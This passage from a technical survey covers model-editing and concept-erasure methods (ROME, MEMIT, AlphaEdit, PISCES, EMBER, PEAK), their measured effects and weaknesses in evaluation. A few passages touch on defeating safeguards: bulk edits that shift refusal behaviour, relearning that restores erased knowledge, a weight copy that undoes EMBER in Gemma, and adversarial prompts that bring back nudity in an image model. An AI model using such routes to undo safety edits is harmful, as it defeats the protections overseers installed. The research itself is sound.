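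| Mistral-7B | Prompt | 90.2 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning was best at teaching the model the new definition and changed almost none of the old classifications. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether the definitions Llama-2 wrote were closer to the old or the new one. After fine-tuning, 366 were closer to the new definition and 71 to the old.

ROME and MEMIT did better on this measure, but even in Llama-2 they left about two-thirds of the classifications unchanged. The prompt method scored low because the models still sorted instances by the ordinary meaning of the word, even though the new definition was in the text. The test itself may be part of the reason, since it first shows the model two solved examples, one of which says that a real publishing company belongs to the category "publisher".

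Instance Change also can't distinguish a new understanding from damage. If an edit redefines "military person" to mean a jockey, the model should stop classifying a soldier as a military person and start classifying a jockey as one, but the measure covers only the soldier. An edit that just damaged the model's concept of a military person could therefore score well. The score can also be negative, as it was for GPT-J with the prompt method (−18.1%), because GPT-J had failed to recognise some of the instances before the edit.

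### Why the instances keep their old category

ROME and its successors change what an MLP layer adds for one key. In ConceptEdit, that key comes from the word "publisher". But when the model processes "Victoria University Press", the MLP layers can add the information that this is a publisher while processing the word "Press". That lookup uses a key for the company, and the edit is not meant to change what the layer adds for that key.

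Wang and colleagues found some support for this by tracing the concept of a publisher in Llama-2. When the prompt asked what type of thing an instance was, restoring MLP layers at the instance's name had the largest effect in the early layers, and attention mattered at the end of the prompt. When the prompt asked for the definition of "publisher", MLP layers and early attention layers both mattered. Hase and colleagues showed that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, but here it is only needed to identify which words supply the information.

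The value is just as narrow as the key. The search looks for a vector that makes the model produce the words of the new definition after one prompt, and such a vector doesn't have to affect how the model classifies anything. The second part of ROME's objective may even work against the edit, because it penalizes changes to the model's predictions after "publisher is a", which is close to preserving the old definition. The effect is probably mild, since the usual MEMIT settings give a penalty of this kind a weight of only 0.0625.

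The wording of the edit may narrow its effect further. In "The definition of publisher is", the words before "publisher" already indicate a definition. If the key picks up some of that context, the edit will be strongest when someone asks for a definition and weaker when "publisher" appears in a question about a company.

The scores for reworded prompts fit this explanation. In GPT-J, MEMIT scored 99.8% at producing the new definition with the original wording, but only 59.8% when the prompt began differently, for instance with "To put it simply, publisher refers to". ROME scored 83.0% on these reworded prompts. Averaging over random snippets evidently doesn't make an edit work for every wording. Meng and colleagues had seen a similar gap with small numbers of facts and suggested that ROME generalises better because it fits the new value exactly. But MEMIT did better than ROME on reworded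 definitions in Llama-2 and Mistral, so the exact fit can't be the whole explanation.

Shared wording can also cause an edit to change the model's responses to prompts it should not affect, though in Rizwan and colleagues' tests, shared wording increased these unwanted changes only modestly.

A prompt can refer to a concept like Harry Potter in still more ways. The question "Who defeated Voldemort?" doesn't contain Harry Potter's name, so the edited key may not appear until the model has already written "Harry Potter" as its answer. An editor could add a separate edit for each nickname, related character and instance, but this would mean making a great many edits to one model. ConceptEdit lists about 19 instances per concept, and a real category such as publishers has thousands.

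### Consequences of an edit

Changing one fact implies that many others need updating. If the Space Needle moved to Paris, for example, it would also be in France. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) credits Cohen and colleagues with naming such consequences the *ripple effects* of an edit. Methods that change one key and one value have no step that works out which other facts need updating.

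A new definition should change what falls under a concept, and Instance Change measures this ripple effect. The highest score in any of Wang and colleagues' tests was 35.6%, for MEMIT in Llama-2 with replacement definitions from a different branch. None of the other three models exceeded 23.1%. Another ripple effect involves reversed statements, which have to be edited separately.

Edits can also have unintended consequences. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that the edited model generates plausible new details with no basis in evidence. This hardly matters in a test with a deliberately false fact, but someone correcting a real person's profession would also get an invented career.

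One remedy is to work out an edit's consequences beforehand and edit them too. MEMIT can edit thousands of facts in one batch, but many of the consequences concern the same subject, and edits that share a key interfere with each other. Some of what belongs to a concept also doesn't fit MEMIT's format. Meng and colleagues list spatial and temporal reasoning, mathematics and linguistic knowledge among the things beyond its scope.

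### Damage from many edits

Wang and colleagues reset the model after each edit, which shows methods at their best. In practice, someone maintaining a model would add new edits on top of old ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested this with ROME and MEMIT, including a run in which MEMIT edited 2,000 facts in GPT-J one at a time. With both methods, scores on similar subjects declined continuously and the model lost earlier edits. ROME lost almost three times as many edits as MEMIT and was more prone to sudden collapse after one bad edit.

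Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the *condition number* of the edited matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector divided by the smallest. When this number is high, a small further change to the matrix can greatly alter its outputs for other keys. In Llama-2-7B, the largest stretching factor of the summed ROME updates rose from 7 after 10 edits to 58 after 200. For MEMIT, it rose from 7 to 935.

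The factor grows because separate updates partly point in the same direction. Ma and colleagues give an extreme case, in which making the same edit $N$ times produces an update $N$ times as strong. Their method, PRUNE, is applied to the total update after the last edit and compresses any stretching factor larger than the largest one in the original matrix. After 100 fact edits with MEMIT, Llama-2 had lost nearly all its ability on general tasks, but with PRUNE it stayed close to the unedited model. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because PRUNE also makes the update smaller overall.

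The experiment was then repeated with ROME on concepts from ConceptEdit. The scores are percentages, and the last column shows accuracy on a two-way test of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Edits | New definition | Unrelated | Instance Change | Inference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 20 | 49.2 | 35.7 | 25 | 24.7 |
| ROME | 50 | 55.4 | 19.9 | 12 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 100 | 28.3 | 5.7 | 10 | 0 |
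| ROME | 200 | 10.1 | 5.3 | −9 | 0 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 20 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 25 | 63.5 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 50 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 8 | 50.5 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 100 | 46.2 | 64.1 | 20 | 53.2 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 200 | 35.8 | 46.7 | 32 | 46.2 |

Concept edits scored lower than the same number of fact edits and ruined the model sooner. ROME performed very badly by every measure after 100 concept edits, whereas Ma and colleagues describe its results after 100 fact edits as still relatively high. PRUNE helped, but the inference score was already near 50% after 50 edits, which is chance for a choice between two options.

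PRUNE's Instance Change score also rose from 8% to 32% between 50 and 200 edits, while the model's performance on the new definitions declined, so at least some of the changed classifications probably result from damage to the model. The samples are also small. If each concept contributed one instance, a score of 25% after 20 edits means five changed answers.

Ma and colleagues conclude that conceptual knowledge is harder to edit because it is more abstract, but the faster collapse may have simpler causes. Every ConceptEdit request begins with "The definition of", so the keys may overlap more than those of assorted facts, and updates for overlapping keys add up. The targets are also longer, and a vector that has to produce a whole definition may need to be larger than one that produces the name of a city.

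AlphaEdit is the best-known method for limiting the damage caused by sequential edits. Fang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. MEMIT scored 65.7% on the original wording and 51.6% on similar subjects, PRUNE scored 68.3% and 49.8%, and AlphaEdit scored 98.9% and 67.9%. AlphaEdit also kept the model's performance on six general language tasks after 3,000 edits, whereas performance with the other methods approached zero after 2,000. The difference was much smaller in GPT-J, where MEMIT scored 98.6% on the original wording and AlphaEdit scored 99.8%.

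Even AlphaEdit lowered Llama-3's score on subjects similar to the edited ones by 22 percentage points, from 89.5% before editing. AlphaEdit protects a sample of Wikipedia facts, which may not represent an edited subject's close neighbours well, and those are what a concept editor most needs to protect.

Fang and colleagues also examined whether editing distorts the model's internal vectors. They recorded the vectors for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits and plotted them in two dimensions. The whole cloud of points moved with the older methods but hardly moved with AlphaEdit. Such plots can misrepresent distances in the original space, but a related check by Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern. After 200 ROME edits, the matrix no longer returned the values that the first 100 edits had installed. With PRUNE, its outputs were much closer to those values.

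Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated Fang and colleagues' main experiment and got nearly the same scores, with 99.3% on the original wording and 69.0% on similar subjects. They could not reproduce the result on one measure, which compares the text a model writes about a subject with reference text that fits the new answer. Fang and colleagues reported an increase from 24.1 to 32.4 for Llama-3, but Suresh and Hariharan measured 3.6 before editing and 3.4 after, and could not find the cause of the discrepancy. It is therefore uncertain how well the edits carry over into longer texts.

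In further tests of up to 10,000 edits, made in steps of 1,000, AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000, the limit of the original tests, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also lowered scores on reading comprehension and on choosing sensible endings for short passages, and changed when the models refused requests. Updating facts could therefore unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

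AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven on newer models, including Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to assumptions about the architecture that these models don't meet. Phi-3, for example, merges some matrices that older models keep separate. In the smallest Llama 3.2 model (1 billion parameters), 91.7% of 2,000 edits succeeded, but the edits cut the score on similar subjects from 85.1% to 60.0%.

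Five thousand edits may be enough for a service that corrects individual facts, but they would change only fifty concepts if each concept needed a hundred edits to cover its names, instances and consequences. Suresh and Hariharan edited only facts, so the limit for concepts could be even lower.

### How far to trust the scores

Many editing scores come from tests that use *teacher forcing*, which gives the model part of the answer. To score a 13-token definition, for example, the program supplies the prompt and checks the model's first token. It then supplies the correct first token, whatever the model predicted, and checks the second, and so on to the end. In real use, a model has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. Yang and colleagues argue in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) that teacher forcing has inflated the results of editing methods.

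Definitions suffer more from this than facts because they are longer, averaging 13 tokens in ConceptEdit and running to 45. After ROME edits, Llama-2 predicted 92.5% of tokens correctly. If its errors were independent, it would write a whole 13-token definition correctly only about 36% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but Wang and colleagues did see a gap between token scores and generated text. They warn that even a perfect token score doesn't guarantee the right text, because small deviations can accumulate as the model writes. In one failed edit, the new definition described a minor planet, but the model wrote about a film from 1945.

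The opposite error also occurs, because a token-by-token test penalises a correct definition that is worded differently from the target. For one concept, the model wrote of "pure chemical compounds" made of several elements, where the target definition had "pure chemical substance". Wang and colleagues therefore also used GPT-4 to assess the meaning.

Tests of specificity have similar faults. Many editing papers use a set of questions called ZsRE to check whether unrelated facts survive an edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 of these questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's answers agreed with the dataset on only about 33% of them, so for most questions the test checks whether an edit has preserved an answer that the model never gave.

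Teacher forcing hides whether the model's own answer agrees with the dataset. Scored by tokens, the model got 40.6% on questions where it agreed and 37.6% where it disagreed. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", the model can predict "Institute of Technology" without any information about the person. Requiring every token to match is too strict, since the model then scored 0.5% even on questions it had answered correctly in its own words.

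CounterFact compares the probabilities of two answers instead of requiring an exact match, which makes it too lenient. Suppose an edit moves one person from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the test then covers a colleague who still works in Illinois. The edited model passes if it gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts, even if its top answer is now Stanford. The 22-point drop after AlphaEdit edits may therefore understate how much the edits disturb other facts.

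Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its unedited version instead of with a list of answers. One such measure calculates how much the edit changes the next-token probabilities right after a question. When the researchers varied how strongly an edit protected other knowledge, these measures responded much more clearly than the older ones.

ConceptEdit checks for side effects by comparing predictions about a randomly chosen concept before and after the edit. If the edit changes the meaning of "military person", the test concept may be "bacteria". The high scores for unrelated concepts in Wang and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that an edit had no side effects. "Police officer" would be a harder test. "Soldier" would be harder still, because someone would first have to decide whether its meaning should change too.

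## Erasing a concept from the weights through sparse features

Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a method called PISCES to erase golf from Gemma. Because one MLP vector can serve several concepts, PISCES first splits the vectors with a sparse autoencoder. It then finds the directions within them that represent golf and rewrites the vectors to steer the model away from golf. Unlike MEMIT and AlphaEdit, PISCES doesn't need an editor to write a list of facts.

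### Splitting an MLP vector into features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns a vector into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder multiplies each strength by a fixed feature vector and adds up the results:

$$v\approx\sum_f m_f\,w_f$$

Here $m_f$ is the strength of feature $f$ and $w_f$ is its vector. Features far outnumber the components of $v$, but only a few features should be strong at once.

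PISCES uses public autoencoders that other researchers trained on the outputs of each MLP layer while the model read ordinary text. It then applies them to the MLP vectors stored in the weights, which the autoencoders never saw in training. Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a layer's output is a weighted sum of its MLP vectors. They treat the encoder as a single matrix multiplication, so encoding the sum gives the same result as encoding each vector and then summing:

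$$\mathrm{Enc}\Big(\sum_i a_i v_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{Enc}(v_i)$$

If the golf feature is strong in the output, some of the MLP vectors must have contributed to it, and encoding each vector separately shows which ones.

The equation is exact only for a linear encoder. Sparse autoencoders normally set weak features to zero, so encoding a sum of vectors can give a different result from encoding each vector separately and adding the results. An autoencoder may therefore describe a single MLP vector less accurately than the outputs it was trained on.

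### Choosing the features

To find features for the culture of Greece, the researchers start from its Wikipedia article. A program ranks the article's words with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words frequent in one text and rare in others. The researchers then pick two to five tokens by hand, in this case "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". The program adds other spellings and tokens with similar embeddings, including the German fragment "griech".

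Next, the program uses vocabulary projection to list the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses most, and keeps features whose lists share more than four tokens with the Greek set. A researcher reads the remaining lists, which usually takes less than a minute. The researchers kept one feature whose list contained almost nothing but forms of "Greek", and rejected another whose list mixed "Greece" with "Italians", "Spaniards" and "Egyptians". Finally, they drop any feature whose removal clearly lowers the model's score on a validation set from MMLU.

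### Rewriting the vectors

PISCES doesn't edit every MLP vector, because rebuilding a vector from its features loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. For each chosen feature, it finds the largest strength $\hat m_f$ that any MLP vector has, and selects the vectors that reach at least a fraction $\tau$ of it:

$$m_f^i\ge\tau\,\hat m_f$$

In each selected vector, it replaces the feature's strength with a negative number and leaves the other strengths alone. It then rebuilds the vector and writes it back into the weights:

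$$\bar m_f^i=-\mu\,\hat m_f,\qquad \bar v_i=\sum_f \bar m_f^i\,w_f$$

Suppose an autoencoder has only two features, golf with the vector $(1,0,0)$ and chess with $(0,1,0)$. It encodes the MLP vector $(2,3,0.5)$ as golf 2 and chess 3, and misses the last component. The highest golf strength of any vector in the layer is 4. With $\tau=0.4$, the cut-off is $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$, so PISCES selects the MLP vector, whose golf strength is 2. With $\mu=4$, it sets golf to $-16$ and rebuilds the vector as $(-16,3,0)$. This reverses the golf component and keeps the chess component, but loses the 0.5 that the autoencoder missed.

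Deleting golf would have given $(0,3,0)$. The reversal also counteracts vectors that PISCES leaves unedited. For example, a second vector with a golf strength of 1 falls below the cut-off and continues to promote golf. If both units fire with strength 1, their combined golf contribution is 3 before any edit, 1 after deletion, and $-15$ after the PISCES edit.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of $\mu$ from 4 to 50, so all their edits actively suppress the concept. This has a drawback for related concepts. After the edit, a unit that activates for both golf and chess also suppresses golf in texts about chess.

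A unit's strength $a_i$ can be negative. A vector that points away from golf promotes golf when the model multiplies it by a negative number, and in that case making its golf component more negative would strengthen the concept. PISCES therefore runs text about the concept through the model, checks whether $a_i$ is usually positive or negative, and chooses the sign of the edited component accordingly. It makes a similar correction for features whose suppressed tokens include the concept's words.

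### The test on 11 concepts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The concepts included Harry Potter, baseball and ancient Rome, as well as sensitive topics such as guns and cannabis. They compared their method with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods that use fine-tuning, RMU and ELM. RMU trains the model so that text about the concept produces random-looking internal vectors, while other text produces the usual ones. ELM trains a low-rank adapter to change the model's output probabilities. For each method and concept, they tried 100 settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions.

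The table gives scores as percentages of the unedited model's score. A good edit has low numbers in the "concept" and "after relearning" columns and high numbers in the other two.

| Model | Method | Concept | Related domains | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
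| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES had the best score on every measure, but its lead in removing the concept was well within the margin of error. On Llama, RMU matched it on every measure except resistance to relearning. After brief training on related text, the PISCES model recovered 65.4% of its original accuracy, while models edited with the other methods recovered 93% or more.

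On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it also cut the MMLU score by 43% and halved the score for coherent writing. The model may have been harder to retrain simply because it was so damaged.

Even with PISCES, relearning restored about 63% of the accuracy that the edit had removed on Llama and about 43% on Gemma. The golf edit initially looked like one of the cleanest, since it cut Gemma's accuracy on golf to 3.8% of its original level with no loss on MMLU, but relearning brought that accuracy back to 76.9%. Accuracy on Harry Potter fell to 4.5% and recovered to only 31.8%.

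The methods also differ in what the edited model writes. After a PISCES edit, the model writes normally but may state something false with confidence. Asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, Gemma answered "Lionel", and in another example a PISCES-edited model named choline as the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. After ELM, Gemma called the Malfoy question a classic joke, and after RMU it repeated that the question was a riddle.

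### Where PISCES falls short

If the autoencoder has no feature for a concept, PISCES has nothing to edit. For uranium, the features it found were about nuclear matters in general, and Gemma kept 36.8% of its accuracy on the topic. For pornography, none of the features matched the concept exactly, and Gemma kept 40%. Across the 11 concepts, Gemma's accuracy on the target concept after the edit was lower when more of the features matched it (a correlation of −0.72).

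However, good features did not make an edit last. All nine golf features matched golf and had clear token lists, but golf was still among the concepts that returned most strongly.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that edits with more features did more harm to general knowledge, with a correlation of −0.64 between the number of features and the MMLU score. They suggest that reconstruction errors accumulate as PISCES rewrites more vectors. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation depends heavily on one concept, guns. Erasing it took 17 features and reduced MMLU to 84.9% of its original level, whereas erasing baseball took 13 and left MMLU at 99.8%. Without guns, the correlation shrinks to about −0.17.

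By the paper's estimate, one PISCES edit to Gemma takes about $5\cdot10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, the same as MEMIT and about a fifth as many as ELM or RMU. Ten edits take hardly more operations than one because they can reuse the vocabulary projections. These figures exclude the computation needed to train an autoencoder for every MLP layer.

PISCES also changes only MLP layers and leaves the embedding matrix as it was, although attention layers may hold part of a concept. Vocabulary projection is less reliable in early layers.

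### Editing the token embeddings

Suslik and colleagues suspected that embeddings were one reason erased knowledge returns so easily. The embeddings of related words share directions, so the vectors for "Hogwarts" and "wand" can carry a link to Harry Potter before any layer has processed them. This information still enters the residual stream after the MLP layers are edited, and further training can build on it. Leaving the embeddings unedited may also require larger changes to the MLP layers, which do more damage to other knowledge.

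Their method, EMBER, collects 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia. It takes the embeddings of all the tokens in these sentences and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

$$A\approx ZY$$

Each column $z_i$ of $Z$ is a feature, and $Y_{i,t}$ is the amount of that feature in the embedding of token $t$. EMBER uses 100 features for Gemma and 200 for Llama. It finds $Z$ and $Y$ by solving a least-squares problem for one while holding the other fixed, then switching. After each update of $Y$, it keeps only the largest 1% of each feature's entries, so each feature appears in only a small group of tokens.

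EMBER keeps a feature if its average weight on tokens found only in the concept sentences is more than twice its average weight on tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then describes what the feature's tokens have in common, without being given the target concept, and separately judges whether that description fits the concept. Writing the description first prevents the model from linking a general feature about magic to Harry Potter merely because the prompt mentions him.

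On average, one or two features remain for Gemma and two or three for Llama. EMBER subtracts them from the concept's tokens:

$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F_C}Y_{i,t}\,z_i$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $F_C$ is the set of chosen features. EMBER subtracts from the original embedding, so it keeps the parts that the factorisation missed, which PISCES loses when it rebuilds a vector. Setting $\delta=1$ would remove exactly the amount of the concept that the factorisation found. But on Gemma, erasure improved rapidly until $\delta$ was about 50, so the most effective edits again reverse the concept's direction instead of just removing it.

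The factorisation takes about 7 seconds for Gemma and 18 for Llama. Suslik and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders on the embeddings, with poor results. A public autoencoder for Gemma gave usable features for only four of eight concepts. For Harry Potter, it found features for magic and witchcraft, whereas EMBER had found a group of names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore and Voldemort. Autoencoders trained on the embeddings found features for more concepts but still erased them much less effectively than EMBER. A vocabulary probably provides too few training examples for an autoencoder, which usually learns from a vast number of activations.

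### Results on 18 concepts

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER on 18 concepts, both alone and combined with three methods that edit MLP layers. One of these, SNMF, is their own and also avoids fine-tuning. It factorises the MLP activations in a similar way, then removes the resulting directions from both matrices of each MLP layer. The other two, RMU and CRISP, fine-tune the model. CRISP uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that respond to the concept, then trains an adapter to suppress them. EMBER therefore involves fine-tuning when combined with RMU or CRISP, but not when used alone or with SNMF or PISCES.

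The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions and close to zero on the open ones.

| Method | Fine-tuning | Concept, choice | Concept, open | Related, choice | Related, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 84.4 | 67.1 | 92.4 | 79.3 |
| EMBER | no | 45.8 | 35.8 | 85.4 | 71.9 |
| SNMF | no | 43.8 | 10.7 | 75.1 | 53.2 |
| SNMF with EMBER | no | 29.1 | 6.7 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
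| CRISP | yes | 36.9 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 43.4 |
| CRISP with EMBER | yes | 26.9 | 10.8 | 79.2 | 56.0 |
| RMU | yes | 22.8 | 4.2 | 78.0 | 44.9 |
| RMU with EMBER | yes | 22.2 | 8.1 | 81.6 | 56.4 |

EMBER alone left too much of the concept in the model to count as erasure, but it improved the other methods. Adding it to SNMF lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the concept from 43.8% to 29.1%, close to guessing. Adding it to CRISP and RMU mainly helped preserve related knowledge. Even so, every combination cut accuracy on open questions about related topics by more than 20 points, and most of this damage doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores.

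Adding EMBER most clearly improved resistance to relearning. After retraining, Llama scored 70% on the multiple-choice questions if RMU alone had erased the concept, but only 47% if EMBER had also edited the embeddings. With CRISP, adding EMBER lowered the score from 76% to 52%. With SNMF and EMBER together, Llama reached only 35%, six points more than before retraining. Gemma also regained six points with SNMF and EMBER. Adding EMBER lowered Gemma's scores after retraining from 56% to 47% with RMU and from 55% to 42% with CRISP.

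It is less certain that EMBER works by removing knowledge from the embeddings. The test questions contain many of the edited tokens, so the edit may partly stop the model from recognising what a question is about. After an edit that included EMBER, Gemma asked for context when given a question about the main character in *Harry Potter*.

Two control experiments help separate these explanations. One replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the vocabulary, and the other added random noise as large as EMBER's changes. On multiple-choice questions, Llama still scored 69.6% with the average embedding and 76.9% with noise, compared with 45.8% after EMBER, so the direction of the edit matters. On open questions, the average embedding lowered the score from 67.1% to 40.9%, close to EMBER's 35.8%. Much of EMBER's effect on open answers could therefore come from making the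 words hard to read.

EMBER changes only 31 to 86 tokens per concept on Gemma and 22 to 174 on Llama, and the tokens' other meanings often survive. With Harry Potter erased, Gemma could still generate text about Prince Harry and the Roman emperor Septimius Severus. Words closely tied to the concept fared worse. After CRISP and EMBER were used together to erase Halloween, a model asked to explain a ghost explained the letter "a" instead. Similar failures occurred with methods that leave the embeddings unchanged, so EMBER is not the only cause.

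EMBER works on English tokens, so the concept may remain accessible through words in other languages. It also leaves the unembedding matrix unchanged, because even small edits there badly harmed the model's writing. In Gemma, the embedding and unembedding matrices are originally identical, so someone with the weights could undo the edit by copying the unembedding matrix over the embedding matrix.

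### Recognising what the model no longer says

The original PISCES test used only open questions. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on PISCES, retested it on eight concepts with both open and multiple-choice questions. They first chose settings for PISCES that worked well on open questions. With these settings, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 11.0% on open questions but only from 86.2% to 76.0% on multiple choice, where it kept about 83% of its advantage over guessing. Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 14.0% on open questions but only from 74.2% to 66.8% on multiple choice.

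This fits the way PISCES selects features. Reversing features that promote golf words stops the model from producing those words. But a multiple-choice question already contains the words, so the model only has to pick an option, which it can do using knowledge that the edit did not change.

Stronger settings, tuned for multiple choice, lowered multiple-choice accuracy on the concept only to 51.5% on Llama and 60.5% on Gemma. They also cut accuracy on open questions about related topics to about half its original level in both models. Adding EMBER lowered the multiple-choice scores further, to 33.5% and 37.0%, and reduced the damage to related topics.

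The retest was also less favourable on open questions. With settings tuned for these questions, Gemma kept about 23% of its accuracy on the concepts and 75% on related topics. The original results for the same eight concepts average about 16% and 85%. The retest used a different grading model and procedure for choosing settings, which may explain the gap.

### Writing sparse features into an image model

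SAeUron and similar methods for image models change sparse features only during generation. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the change permanent. Its first steps resemble those of PISCES, but it then fine-tunes the weights.

PEAK trains its autoencoder on the outputs of one cross-attention block in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses one block for styles and another for objects and nudity, and picks each by disabling the blocks in turn to see which change damages the pictures most. The autoencoder has 1,280 features, of which about 32 are active at each position in the picture.

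PISCES chooses features by the words they promote in the output. An image model doesn't output words, so PEAK chooses features by the prompts that activate them. For nudity, it compares 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". It scores each feature by multiplying its average strength by the share of denoising steps at which it ranks among the strongest. PEAK keeps the features that score high with the target prompts and low with the others.

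Jiang and colleagues then train the cross-attention weights for 100 steps to reduce the following quantity, averaged over positions in the picture:

$$\frac{1}{|F_C|}\sum_{f\in F_C}m_f^2+\frac{\lambda}{|\bar F_C|}\sum_{f\in\bar F_C}\big(m_f-m_f^{0}\big)^2$$

Here $F_C$ is the set of target features and $\bar F_C$ is the set of all other features. A feature's strength is $m_f$ in the edited model and $m_f^0$ in the original. The first sum drives the target features' strengths to zero, and the second keeps the other features' strengths at their original values. Like the least-squares edits, the objective specifies both what to change and what to preserve. But the features depend nonlinearly on the weights, so PEAK uses gradient descent to approach the solution.

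Without the protective sum, FID rose from 41.6 to 184.9 and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well. PISCES has no such term and instead limits side effects by editing few vectors and leaving their other features alone.

On 4,703 risky prompts, a detector found 582 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 138 after UCE, 54 after RECE, and 6 after PEAK. PEAK also resisted prompts designed to bring nudity back. The strongest attack, which uses the edited model's internals to search for such prompts, succeeded in 16.1% of cases against PEAK and 86.4% against UCE. The choice of features matters, since the same training with randomly chosen features left 619 exposed body parts.

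For simpler concepts, PEAK improved less on UCE, which needs no autoencoder or training. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 13.7% of pictures after PEAK and 14.0% after UCE, though PEAK preserved other styles better (81.6% against 73.3%). Both methods removed nearly every trace of the cartoon dog Snoopy and left other characters almost unchanged.

Jiang and colleagues call PEAK's erasure persistent, but they tested it only with three prompt-based attacks. They did not retrain the edited model on related pictures, and retraining of this kind restored much of the knowledge erased by PISCES.

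## Adding or removing a direction in the residual stream

PISCES and EMBER break a concept into several features and edit the vectors that contain them. A simpler approach treats the whole concept as one direction in the residual stream. It rests on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) describes as the claim that linear subspaces of a network's internal vectors encode concepts. In the simplest case the subspace is a line, so a concept such as golf has a unit vector $u$, and $u\cdot h$ measures how strongly the vector $h$ represents golf.

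### Finding the direction

Most methods start with two sets of texts, one that contains the concept and one that doesn't. They run the model on both and record the residual stream at a chosen layer. The *difference of means* is the average vector of the first set minus the average vector of the second:

$$u\;\propto\;\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h\;-\;\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h$$

Wu and colleagues use 72 texts of each kind per concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the first set contains a second language model's answers to ordinary instructions, written so that they mention the bridge. The second set contains normal answers from the model they want to steer. Whatever the two sets share cancels out, but any other difference between them ends up in $u$ along with the bridge.

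A *linear probe* is a small classifier trained on the same vectors. It computes $w\cdot h$ and converts the result into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ until the probability is high for the first set and low for the second. The direction is $w$, scaled to length one. A sparse autoencoder is a third source of directions, because each of its features has a vector. Training it requires no labelled examples, but someone still has to find the feature that matches the concept.

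All three give one direction at one layer. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) instead uses a nonlinear learning method to find important linear directions at every layer and combines them to detect or steer a concept.

### Adding and subtracting it

Take a stream with two components, a golf direction $u=(0.6,0.8)$ and a vector $h=(2,1)$. The amount of golf in $h$ is $u\cdot h=0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$.

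To steer towards golf, a program adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h'=h+\alpha u$$

With $\alpha=3$, the vector becomes $(3.8,3.4)$ and the amount of golf rises to 5. To remove golf, the program subtracts exactly the amount that is there:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u=(I-uu^\top)h$$

This gives $(0.8,-0.6)$, which contains no golf. Steering with $\alpha=-2$ would have given the same result, but only because $h$ contained a golf amount of 2. The same steering would give a vector with no golf an amount of $-2$, whereas removal by projection would leave it unchanged.

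Removing golf still affects any concept whose direction overlaps with golf's. If tennis had the direction $(1,0)$, its overlap with golf would be $0.6$. Removing golf would change the tennis direction to $(0.64,-0.48)$, which has length $0.8$ and points in a different direction.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

After a program has removed one direction, a new probe might find the concept along another. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out what it takes to prevent this. Let $X$ be the internal vector for a random text, and let $Z$ be 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A linear classifier predicts $Z$ from $b+w\cdot X$. The vectors are *linearly guarded* if no such classifier does better than one that ignores $X$ and always gives the same output, whichever convex loss one uses to score them. (The usual losses for training classifiers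 are convex, meaning that their graphs curve upwards.)

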